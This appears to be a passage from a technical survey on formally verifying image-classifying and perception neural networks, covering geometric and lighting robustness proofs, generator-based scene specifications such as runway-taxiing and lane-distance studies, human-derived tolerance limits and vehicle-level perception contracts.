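Because these transformations have only a few parameters, a verifier can also search the parameter values directly. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* presents GeoRobust, which looks for the combination of rotation, scaling and other changes that most harms the network's output. It runs the network on transformed images without examining its layers, so it can analyse networks that are too large for bound propagation. It is guaranteed to find the worst combination only if there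 is a known limit to how quickly the output can change between the points it tries.

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) simplifies the search with a Hilbert curve, a single line that winds through the whole space of parameters. The method, H²V, searches along this line instead of over an angle and a scale at once. Points close together on the line are also close together in the original space, so the output still cannot change arbitrarily fast between them. The limit is weaker than before, though, because with two parameters the possible change grows with the square root of the distance along the line. Zhang and colleagues also applied H²V to long sequences of frames from the video datasets Kinetics and UCF101.

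These methods need a limit on how fast the network's score can change. DeepG needs one only for pixel values, which it can calculate from the interpolation formula. H²V estimates its limit during the search, and if the estimate is too low, the search may skip the region that contains the counterexample. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that H²V could in theory settle on a local minimum and report robustness incorrectly. Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound, so its result is best read as a thorough test rather than a proof.

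### Smoothing over brightness or angle

Randomized smoothing can also vary the few parameters of a transformation at random instead of adding noise to every pixel. Fischer and colleagues (2020) do this, as do Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), who call their method transformation-specific smoothing (TSS).

For brightness, for example, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often when a random amount b, with standard deviation σ, is added to the whole image. If the scene gets brighter by β, the total added is b + β, which only shifts the distribution of b. The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) therefore applies to the brightness change itself. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the label stays the same for any change of up to 0.23, or 59 brightness steps, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. The largest such change has an L2 size of about 12.9 in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas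 ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify an L2 radius of at most about 0.95.

Two rotations of 5 degrees give a different image from one rotation of 10 degrees, because each interpolation blurs the picture slightly, and a certificate has to allow for the difference. Batten et al. and Cohen et al. set smoothing aside because it gives only probabilistic guarantees. This objection seems minor for a deployed system, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong certificate is small compared with the doubt about whether the transformation matches anything that happens in front of the camera.

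### Real lighting and blur

The formula αp + β applies the same adjustment to every pixel, much as a change in exposure does. But a low sun brightens one side of a street and shades the other, and headlights at night light up a sign and leave the pedestrian beside it dark. A proof for all α and β in some range covers neither case, since no single pair of values produces these effects. Engineers could add a few parameters to let brightness vary across the image, but they would then have to decide which patterns of light are realistic.

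A camera cannot record anything brighter than white, so the correct formula for very bright scenes is min(1, αp + β), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − αp − β). A verifier for ReLU networks can handle this as one more layer, but the layer adds neurons that may need case splits.

How hard blur is to verify depends on how it is described. If b is a blurred copy of the image x, the mixture x + t(b − x) goes from sharp to blurred as t goes from 0 to 1. Every pixel is exactly linear in t, so no sampling or correction is needed. When a lens drifts out of focus, however, each point of light spreads over a widening area. The pixel values then follow curves, which a tool has to enclose as DeepG does for rotation. Motion blur depends on the direction and length of the movement, so it needs at least two parameters.

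### Camera movement and the MetaRoom benchmark

When a camera moves through a room, near objects shift more than distant ones and new surfaces come into view. No formula applied to a single photograph can reproduce this, because the photograph does not record how far away each object is. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Hu and colleagues proposed for VNN-COMP, therefore starts from a three-dimensional model, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as a very dense cloud of points representing an indoor scene. A program makes the image for a camera position by projecting each point onto the picture and keeping the nearest one at every pixel. The networks assign one of 20 labels to each image of 32 × 56 pixels.

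Each problem in the benchmark involves either a tiny shift, such as 10 micrometres forwards or backwards, or a tiny turn, such as 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. A robot driving at half a metre per second with a camera taking 30 frames per second moves about 17 millimetres between frames, roughly 1,700 times as far as the 10-micrometre shift.

If the camera's 56-pixel width covers 60 degrees, each pixel covers about 1.1 degrees, and the turn moves the picture by about 1/4,300 of a pixel. With smooth interpolation, even pixels at the sharpest edge would change by only 0.06 of a brightness step, so an ordinary 8-bit camera would nearly always record the same image before and after.

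The benchmark's images may change more than that. A pixel takes its colour from only the nearest point, so it keeps its value until a point crosses into it from a neighbouring pixel, and then the colour can jump. These jumps may be one reason the ranges are so small. They also rule out a correction like DeepG's, because the rate of change has no limit at a jump.

Each proof covers the nominal position and 10 micrometres either side, so covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 proofs. Covering a 10-degree turn would take 20,000. Covering every combination of position and direction would take a billion proofs for each scene, and each proof would have to allow both movements at once, which MetaRoom's problems do not. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing verifiers and for showing how to state a camera-movement property, but its certificates give almost no assurance about a moving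 robot.

### Flat transformations and real viewpoints

A flat transformation treats the photograph as a sheet of paper. Some movements of a camera have nearly that effect, as the table shows.

| Change to the flat image | Real event with a similar effect | What the flat change leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The camera tilts sideways around its line of sight | New scenery in the corners |
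| Shift | The camera turns slightly | New scenery at the edge, and distortion in larger turns |
| Scaling | The lens zooms | When the camera itself moves forward, near objects grow faster than distant ones |
| Brightness and contrast | The exposure changes | Shadows, glare and reflections |

Moving the camera sideways has no equivalent in the table. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre to the left, a pedestrian 5 metres away shifts by 100 pixels in the picture, while a building 50 metres away shifts by 10. The movement may also reveal a child who was behind a parked car, and rotating or shifting the original photograph cannot show that child.

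For a flat object, a single formula does describe the change of viewpoint. It is called a homography, and it sends the point (x, y) to

> ((ax + by + c)/(gx + hy + 1), (dx + ey + k)/(gx + hy + 1)).

The division makes the far side of the object smaller, as perspective does. Rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing are the special cases with g = h = 0. Road signs and runways are nearly flat, so a homography would be a much better specification for Cohen and colleagues' runway application than a rotation is. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies the Lipschitz approach to homographies. Homographies also exactly describe how the image changes when a camera turns without changing position, whatever the shape of the scene, except for new scenery that appears at the edges.

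Interpolation can also produce a different image from the one a camera would record. Suppose a black-and-white edge runs through the middle of a pixel, so that three neighbouring pixels read 0, 0.5 and 1. If the scene moves right by half a pixel, the edge falls exactly between two pixels, and a camera that averages the light over each pixel records 0, 0 and 1. Interpolation gives 0, 0.25 and 0.75, which is a softer edge. The formula that Cohen and colleagues use also fills the missing corners of a rotated image with black. This is harmless for MNIST, which has black backgrounds, but a real photograph of a street wouldn't have those black corners. The theorem covers the images that the software generates, and it applies to real ones only if these differences don't change the network's output.

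### What changes when rotation replaces the norm ball

The clearest advantage of varying a single parameter, such as the rotation angle, is that a person can check whether the correct label stays the same. The experiments with edited digits showed that the correct label can change inside a norm ball, and nobody can inspect a whole ball to find out whether it does. Rotating a 7 from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps gives 61 pictures, which cover nearly the whole range, and a person can quickly confirm that they all still show a 7. The person can also see where the range has to stop, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Both checks still rely on human judgement.

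The gain is smaller with many parameters. Ten settings for each of six parameters produce a million images, and combined changes can spoil an image even when each change alone would be harmless.

Testing also competes better with proof when the set has few dimensions. A developer can quickly run a network on copies of an image rotated in steps of a tenth of a degree, and any wrong answer is a real counterexample. In the CIFAR-10 rotation test, Super-DeepG certified 65 of the 74 images that the network classified correctly when upright. Testing the other nine on a fine grid of angles would show which ones the network misclassifies at some angle and which are probably robust but could not be proved so by the tool. Proof adds certainty about the angles between those tested, which matters most when the network could fail only within a narrow range of angles.

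Replacing the norm ball with a set of rotations does not solve the coverage problem. The rotations of one photograph form a curve through the space of all images. To lie on that curve, a photograph of another pedestrian, or of the same pedestrian a second later, would have to match a rotated copy in every pixel. Adding a small norm ball around each copy helps little, because such balls contain hardly any other photographs. Each proof therefore still concerns a single dataset image and takes that image's label from the dataset.

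## Can a proof range over scenes instead of dataset images?

A proof can cover scenes that nobody has photographed if a formula or a network produces the images. The engineer describes a scene by a few scene parameters s, such as a car's distance from a lane marking and its angle to it. A function G, which may be a generative model or a mathematical model of a camera, turns s into an image. The perception network P then estimates some quantity from that image. The specification is:

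> |P(G(s)) − v(s)| ≤ τ for every s in S,

where v(s) is the true value of the quantity, S is the range of scenes to cover and τ is the tolerance. Nobody has to label the image G(s), because the right answer follows from the numbers that produced it.

This lets verifiers work on correctness directly, which they couldn't do before because neither the operating domain D nor the labelling oracle O had a formula. The set of images that G produces from S does have one, and v supplies the right answer for each image. A successful proof shows that P is correct, within the tolerance, on every image in that set. Whether P is also correct on photographs depends on how closely G's images match what a camera would record.

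If G is a neural network, G and P together form one longer network whose inputs are the scene parameters. The verifier can then search a space of two or three dimensions instead of thousands, although it has to follow the values through G's layers as well as P's.

### Generate and Verify

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied this construction to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They worked as follows:

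1. They collected 10,000 images from the front camera of a car in AirSim, a driving simulator, and recorded the distance and yaw angle (the car's angle to the marking) for each. They cropped the images, turned them black and white and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels.
2. They trained a decoder G, a small network that takes a distance and an angle and reproduces the image.
3. They trained the distance estimator P separately, on the same images.
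4. They divided the range of scenes into a 20 × 20 grid. For each cell, they asked a solver called dReal whether any scene in it makes P's estimate wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

The grid covered distances from 0.37 to 3 metres on one side of the marking and angles from about −2 to 10 degrees, in cells of 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added random breaks to the marking in about half of the training images, to imitate worn paint. The decoder learned an extra input that controls the width of the break.

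| | Distance and angle | With breaks in the marking |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Proved correct | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample found | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The first grid took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. P is accurate enough on G's images in at least 55% of the region. A single bad scene is enough to refute a whole cell, so the 14% is not a failure rate.

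A counterexample here is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can learn much more from it than from a list of altered pixels. In the first experiment, P failed close to the marking at negative angles and about 3 metres away at positive ones. An engineer can place the simulated car at a counterexample's distance and angle and see whether P also fails on the simulator's image. This check matters because a decoder that draws a scene badly can cause a failure that the simulator's image would not.

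The second experiment had a very weak specification. Its distances ran only from 0.75 to 1 metre, so a network that always answered "0.875 metres" would never have been wrong by more than 0.125 metres, a quarter of the tolerance. P still violated the specification in at least 36% of cells. The experiment also showed a problem with learned inputs. Serrano and colleagues had to limit the capacity of the network that learned the extra input, so that changing the break would not alter the rest of the view. If the marking had moved too, the distance given to G would have been wrong for the image.

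### An exact camera model

A learned decoder only approximates the simulator. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, had earlier avoided this by choosing a scene simple enough to calculate exactly. The scene is a flat road with a centre line and two side lines under a black sky. The camera stays at a fixed height but can move sideways and turn. A formula calculates each pixel's brightness by tracing a ray from the pixel to the road. The network receives a 32 × 32 greyscale image and estimates the camera's angle and its offset from the centre line.

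Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the camera positions into small tiles. For each tile, it calculates the lowest and highest value that every pixel can take, which gives a box of images. A solver then finds the lowest estimate l′ and the highest estimate u′ that the network can give over the box. If the true value in the tile lies between l and u, the error is at most

> max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose the true offset in a tile lies between 3.0 and 3.1 and the network's estimates lie between 2.8 and 3.4. The error is then at most 0.4, the distance from 3.0 to 3.4. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, the width of the tile, because the calculation does not track which estimate belongs to which position. Smaller tiles reduce this effect and shrink the boxes, but there are more tiles to check.

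Each pixel box in the MetaRoom benchmark covers only a tiny camera turn or movement, such as 10 micrometres either way. Yang and Rinard used 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, to cover offsets of up to 40 units either way (about 2 metres at their suggested scale of 5 centimetres per unit) and angles of up to 60 degrees either way. The simple scene helped because its painted lines fade gradually into the road, so a small movement changes each pixel only a little.

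The solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The table compares the solver's proven bounds with the largest errors that Yang and Rinard found by testing positions within the tiles.

| | Largest error found by testing | Proved bound everywhere | Proved bound on 99% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 2.65 units (13 cm) |
| Angle | 4.08° | 7.13° | – |

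The true worst offset error therefore lies between 46 and 63 centimetres. An error that large would be serious for a car, but errors above 13 centimetres can occur on at most 1% of the positions. Neither an average error nor a norm-ball certificate gives this information. The proof used no dataset images, although Yang and Rinard trained the network on 130,000 images generated with the same camera formula.

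Their definition of error also allows for ambiguous images. If two camera positions produce the same image, the network's error is the distance from its output to whichever true offset is further away. When the two offsets are 2 units apart, no network can have an error below 1 on that image. A large bound can therefore mean that the image lacks the necessary information, in which case a better network would not help.

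Yang and Rinard describe their result as the first proof that a neural network's output is correct, within a tolerance, for every input of interest. The claim is fair for the world they defined, which has a perfectly uniform road surface and no other vehicles, shadows or worn paint.

### An aircraft on a simulated runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues needed a learned G because their scenes came from a flight simulator. Their network uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre of a runway and how far its heading is off. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

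They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables, which have no fixed meaning. The latent variables account for differences between images from the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

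Verification required several simplifications. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), the original images were in colour and measured 200 × 360 pixels. The steering network takes 8 × 16 grey images, so each image was reduced from 216,000 values to 128. The GAN's generator was unsuitable for most verifiers, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it. All 10,000 training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

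The verifier divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and found the lowest and highest steering angle the network could give in each. Together with the aircraft's equations of motion, these limits proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. From headings within 10 degrees of straight, it ends up near the centre line within 16 seconds.

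The proof covers only a chosen range of the latent variables. In their initial results, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced unnatural details when these variables were near −1 or 1, the ends of their range, so they limited the variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the possible combinations. Their tests suggested that the remaining images represented the training data about as well as the full set did, so the decision was reasonable. But it had no physical basis, because nobody knows which runway conditions a value of 0.9 represents.

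### The CAMUS proposal

Developers of self-driving cars already use simulators with parameters for the weather, the road and the number and position of pedestrians. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020) proposed including the simulator in the proof as G. They would prove that the perception network recovers the relevant parameters from every image the simulator can produce, then separately prove that driving decisions based on those parameters are safe. If traffic rules differ between countries, only the proof about decisions has to be repeated.

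Their experiment was a toy version of this. The images were grids of black and white pixels in which each white pixel was an obstacle, and the network had to warn whenever an obstacle lay in the lower half. The solver Z3 proved that the network never missed one, in 0.04 seconds for 3 × 3 images, 30 seconds for 5 × 5 and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. None of the three other solvers they tried finished the 7 × 7 case within an hour.

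The experiment did not test the main idea, because "a white pixel in the lower half" can be written directly as a formula and the proof contained no simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left translating a realistic simulator into logic to future work and expected it to be difficult. Most systems verified since then use a small network trained to imitate the simulator, as Serrano and colleagues did.

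### Learned changes to a dataset image

Some changes, such as snowfall or a different time of day, are too complicated for the hand-written formulas that describe rotation or brightness. A generative model can learn them from examples. If G(x, z) is the image that results from applying a change z to a dataset image x with label y, the specification is:

> f(G(x, z)) = y for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ r.

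Some methods still use a ball, but in a space of learned changes instead of pixels. Wong and Kolter (2020) learned such sets from pairs of images that show the same thing before and after a change, including image corruptions and different lighting. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2021) verified classifiers along line segments in a generative model's latent space. Katz and colleagues describe using the method to test a classifier as a human face turns. Wu and colleagues (2022) joined a learned model of a change to a classifier so that a verifier could treat both as one network. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) tried to avoid the computation needed to follow values through a large decoder by adding an invertible part to the network under test.

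The distribution-shift benchmark in VNN-COMP has the form Wu and colleagues used. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the generative model takes an MNIST digit and a description of a shear, which slants the digit. Another network calculates the average shear for that digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right label for every image generated from a shear in a ball around that average. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the fixed image and the other 8 apparently describe the shear.

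An exact shear needs only one parameter, so a learned model makes this proof harder than necessary. But shear is a useful test case because anyone can compare the model's output with a correctly slanted digit. No such comparison is possible for snow, where a learned model would help most.

As with rotations, every proof over learned changes starts from one dataset image and its label, so learned changes add little coverage. They also make the range of changes harder to interpret. An engineer can decide whether a camera might tilt by 10 degrees, but a radius r in a learned space has no unit. To find out what it includes, somebody has to look at samples and judge whether they are realistic and still show the same object.

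### Two benchmarks that test something else

VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark uses scene parameters without a dataset image. Its generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four noise values and produces an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, much like the specification at the start of this section. The second network is the GAN's own discriminator, trained together with the generator, so a proof shows only that the two networks agree. The property can hold even if the generator draws a vehicle at 25 metres when given 20, as long as the discriminator estimates 20 from that image. The benchmark's proposers present it as a test of generative networks, and it suits that purpose.

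The LinearizeNN benchmark reuses the combined generator and controller from the taxiing work. The verifier must show that, in each small region, the combined network's output stays within a margin of a linear formula. These formulas make the aircraft's motion easier to analyse afterwards. But they approximate the network, so the proof does not compare the network's output with the aircraft's true position.

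### World models

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, designed G so that all of its inputs have a physical meaning. The vehicle's position and speed determine the geometry of the picture, and a few other inputs, for conditions such as lighting, rescale and shift its brightness. An engineer can therefore name the conditions that a range of these inputs covers, unlike those covered by a range of GAN noise. The lighting inputs enter only in the last layers, which makes it hard for them to move an object, the problem that Serrano and colleagues had to work around.

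They compared their models with earlier GANs on simulator images held out from training. The table gives the root mean square error of the pixel values and SSIM, a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For taxiing, it includes only the largest of their three models.

| Scene | Model | Parameters | Pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN from Katz and colleagues | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
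| Taxiing | Smaller network that they verified | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The braking scenes come from a benchmark by Cai, Fan and Bak, in which a car has to stop before it hits an obstacle. The earlier GANs scored poorly on SSIM, and Akinwande and colleagues observe that they reproduced the average brightness of the road scene but lost its structure. The existing proofs for this benchmark therefore concern images that barely resemble the simulator's.

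Verification itself has improved quickly. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided with the grey GAN. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000, proving that the car stops in time in 6,536 cells and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With the colour world model, after 550 hours they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed.

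For the colour version, they replaced the benchmark's distance estimator with a smaller network that is easier to verify. Its average error is 0.38 metres, more than twice the 0.17 metres of an estimator of the original type and size. In tests limited to 10 hours of computation, they proved 120 cells with the smaller network and 10 with the larger one.

### Measuring the gap to real images

These guarantees apply only to images that G can produce. Researchers have measured how representative those images are in several ways, most simply with a similarity score. Serrano and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.823 for their decoder, but they measured it on the decoder's training images. SSIM is also a poor guide to content, as Sharif and colleagues showed with pictures of two different animals.

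Katz and colleagues developed a measure that suits verification better. For each training image, they used a verifier to search the latent variables for the closest generated image of the same scene, measured by L2 distance. The generator's recall is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of a generated one. When they were looking for a simpler generator, they found that one candidate produced only views from between two dashes of the centre line. This was mode collapse, a common GAN failure in which the generator learns to fool the discriminator with a narrow range of images. A proof based on this generator would not have covered any view with a dash in it. The measure revealed the problem because the candidate's distances were clearly larger, and they rejected the candidate.

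They also compared the steering network's estimates on generated and simulator images and found similar errors on both. This comparison is the most relevant to the proof, because two images can differ in ways that do not affect P. However, it used only a sample of scenes, and P's output could still differ between the two kinds of image in other scenes.

A recall distance can be turned into a bound on P's error. Let x be a camera image of scene s. If some generated image of the same scene lies within distance r of x, and P's output changes by at most η within that distance of any generated image, then

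> |P(x) − v(s)| ≤ η + τ.

A scene-based proof supplies τ, and a robustness proof around the generated images could supply η. Norm-ball robustness would then have the clear purpose of covering the difference between a generated image and a real one. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with noise as future work.

With current models, the balls would have to be large. The colour world model's root mean square pixel error is 0.118. Even if its pixel values run from −1 to 1, as its output layer suggests, this is about 15 brightness steps out of 255. The largest pixel error is at least the root mean square error, so an L∞ ball around a generated image needs a radius of at least 15/255 to reach a typical simulator image, nearly twice the usual 8/255. The taxiing model would need at least 4/255, which is more realistic.

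The distance r also has to hold for new images, and the only way to support that is to test a sample. If 9,900 of 10,000 randomly chosen camera images lay within r of a generated image, the formula used earlier for certified accuracy would imply, at 95% confidence, that at least 97.8% of new images from the same source do too. On a real road, somebody would have to record the true distance and angle for every image. Training and checking G therefore require labelled images, even though the specification doesn't. With 10,000 labelled images, an engineer could also test P directly, and the proof would then mainly add assurance about rare scenes between the tested ones.

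Yang and Rinard suggest checking whether a given image lies in one of their boxes. This is easy to test, whereas they know of no practical way to decide whether their camera model could produce the image. If the image lies in a box, the network's answer is close to its answer for some image the model could produce, and the proof covers that image. A photograph of an actual road would probably fail this test because of its texture and noise, and the system would then detect that the proof does not apply.

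None of the studies described here measured the gap between G and a real camera. Serrano, Katz, Akinwande and their colleagues all compared G with a simulator, so the errors they report don't include the difference between the simulator and the world. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces, but they cite evidence that failures found in world models have carried over to real systems. That supports using G to look for failures, but proving that none exist requires that every failure on camera images also show up on G's images.

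### What a failure of G would hide

The most obvious danger is that the generator omits conditions the aircraft could meet. The taxiing generator was trained on simulated images of one stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. A proof based on it does not cover snow, glare or a vehicle on the runway. Measuring recall will not reveal these gaps if the comparison images come from the same stretch.

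G can also draw an object in the wrong place. Suppose it draws a lane marking 20 centimetres further away than the scene parameters specify. The proof shows that P's estimate is within 25 centimetres of the specified distance, so P could be wrong by up to 45 centimetres on that image. The error is hardest to notice when P has it too. If the recorded distances in the training data are all 20 centimetres too short, G and P both learn the same shift, and the proof succeeds as easily as with correct data. Serrano and colleagues trained both networks on the same images. Their distances came from a simulator and were presumably accurate, but measurements on a real road could contain such an error.

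More complicated scenes make both problems worse. The verified examples have two main scene parameters and at most a few more for appearance. Dividing each parameter into 20 intervals gives 400 cells for two parameters and 64 million for six. Serrano and colleagues' solver needed up to 2.6 hours per cell, and at that speed a single process would take about 19,000 years to check 64 million cells. Modern verifiers are much faster and can divide some parameters more coarsely than others, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect a realistic driving simulator to have thousands or millions of variables.

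A few parameters describe most of what matters about lane markings and runways, because they are flat, painted and built to a standard. Pedestrians differ in clothing, posture and size, and they may be carrying or pushing objects or standing behind them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that within the proof a pedestrian is whatever pattern of pixels the simulator draws for one. A proof that P detects every simulated pedestrian would cover real ones only if the simulator could draw all of them closely enough. Checking that would again require knowing what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian.

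## Can the specification come from human performance or from the task of the whole system?

A generator can draw lane markings because a few numbers describe them, but nobody has a similar description of pedestrians. Researchers have tried two ways to get a specification without such a description. One is to measure how much change to an image people tolerate and require the same of a network. The other is to start from what the whole vehicle must do and calculate how large a perception error it can tolerate.

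### How much change do people tolerate?

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image should not affect a network's decision if it does not affect a person's. In the digit experiments described earlier, people's responses showed that some norm balls were too large. Hu and colleagues instead use people's responses to set how large a change the network should tolerate.

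They first needed a single measure that would work for frost as well as for blur. They chose VIF, an image-quality score that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 meaning all of it. The visual change is then

> Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

or 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image. To choose realistic alterations, they used a published checklist of hazards in computer vision, and they tested eight, including frost, defocus blur, noise and changes in contrast.

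About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. For each alteration, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. They sorted the pairs by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs, that point was 0.84, so people still recognised cars in images that had lost most of the information that VIF measures.

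These limits go into two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** the network must be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the network must keep its original answer as often within the limit as it does under the very slightest alterations. This requirement has its own limit (0.91 for frost), and checking it takes no labels.

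The table shows some of the results for correctness-preservation, as the drop in accuracy for the best and worst network in each test.

| Images and alteration | Human limit on Δᵥ | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise | 0.91 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ImageNet, frost | 0.84 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| ImageNet, defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, frost | 0.61 | 1.9 points | 5.3 points |
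| CIFAR-10, JPEG compression | 0.60 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 0.63 | 0.8 points | 8.0 points |

None of the 13 networks met the requirements at 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 failures are clear, but the ImageNet ones partly reflect a strict test. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 0.45 points on noisy images, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have needed to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible because it was already 99.5% accurate on clean ones.

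Hu and colleagues check the requirements by sampling 200 batches of 50 images, because the requirements concern averages over a distribution of images that nobody can write down. A proof about every image within the limit would also hold the network to a higher standard than people meet, since the limit marks where their average accuracy drops and they still misjudge some images below it. The human data could still help a verifier choose the range of contrast or brightness settings for a proof, and would justify that range better than convenience does.

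The dataset's labels still define the correct answers, and the participants determine only how far an image may change. A network that gives every image the same answer would satisfy both requirements, as it would the same-answer version of norm-ball robustness, so an engineer would have to add a minimum accuracy on unaltered images. The limits also apply only to the task and kind of image on which people were tested. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the blurrier CIFAR-10 images, and limits for cars are a poor guide to limits for pedestrians.

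### A specification for the vehicle

Seshia and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could write a formal specification for human-like perception, pointed out that the system around the network often has one. Their example is automatic emergency braking. A camera feeds a network that detects objects, and a controller brakes when one is close. The requirement for the whole car is:

> G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

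G means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and of an object in its surroundings. The formula requires the vehicle to be more than Δ away from every object whenever it is moving. It contains no pixels or labels, and an engineer can check it by measuring distances. It is only a safety requirement, because a vehicle that never moves also satisfies it.

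Deriving the specification from the task of the whole system changes which perception errors matter. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and must stop more than 2 metres away. Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the car must start braking more than 12 metres from the obstacle. It moves 1 metre between camera images, so the controller must brake by the time the obstacle is 13 metres away. If the controller brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 16 metres, the network may overestimate the distance by anything less than 3 metres.

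A distance error of 20 metres does no harm when the obstacle is 60 metres away, and neither does mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist if the distance is right. Missing the pedestrian at 13 metres breaks the requirement. Norm-ball robustness treats all wrong labels alike, whereas *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) is based on the observation that some vision failures endanger a robot more than others. It calculates the set of states from which the robot would reach an unsafe state, without searching directly through all possible images.

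Seshia and colleagues warn that deriving a specification for the network from a system requirement is difficult. They had earlier derived conditions on the network's inputs from such a requirement, but these only showed where to look for counterexamples and were not a specification for the network.

They also define a property of the network itself, semantic robustness. Let s and s′ be descriptions of two scenes, including the road, the vehicles and the pedestrians, and let R be the process that turns a description into an image. Then:

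> for all s and s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

The first ≈ means that the scenes are similar, and the second means that the outputs are similar. Unlike norm-ball robustness, semantic robustness covers two scenes that differ only in that a pedestrian has moved 5 centimetres to the left. But it is still a stability property, and like the proofs about generated scenes, it depends on R being realistic. Seshia and colleagues say that much work remains on describing the space of scenes and the rendering process.

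### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how far the perception system's output may be from the truth in each situation. The engineer proves that the vehicle is safe as long as the contract holds, then tests whether the real perception system keeps to it. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, developed such a method for a small electric car that has to stay in its lane. The car must keep the centre of its front axle within 2 metres of the lane's centre line, starting from at most 1.2 metres away and at most 15 degrees off course. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software turns them into estimates of the car's offset and heading. The method works as follows:

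1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into regions.
2. In each region, run the perception system on sample images and fit a linear formula that predicts its typical estimate from the true offset and heading. The formula captures any consistent bias.
3. Ask a solver for the estimate closest to the typical one that would make the controller steer the car out of the safe set at the next step. The allowance r is just below the distance to that estimate.
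4. Replace the perception system with a component that may return any estimate within r of the typical one, and prove that the controller keeps the car safe. Hsieh and colleagues did this on the controller's program code with a tool called CBMC.
5. Run the perception system on new labelled images and count how often its estimate is within the allowance.

The proof in step 4 involves a few physical quantities and a short program, so the size of the network does not matter. Steps 2 and 5 only require running the network. The true offset and heading come from measurement, so nobody has to judge what an image shows. This works because the network estimates a position. Somebody would still have to label the objects for a network that has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag.

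Hsieh and colleagues carried out both steps on images from the simulator Gazebo. They note that the actual vehicle could be used instead, at a higher cost, with a sensor such as GPS recording its true position. Over 90% of the estimates were within the allowance in some conditions, but the match was poor in other parts of the state space. They attribute this to the strict condition that their safety proof imposes at every step.

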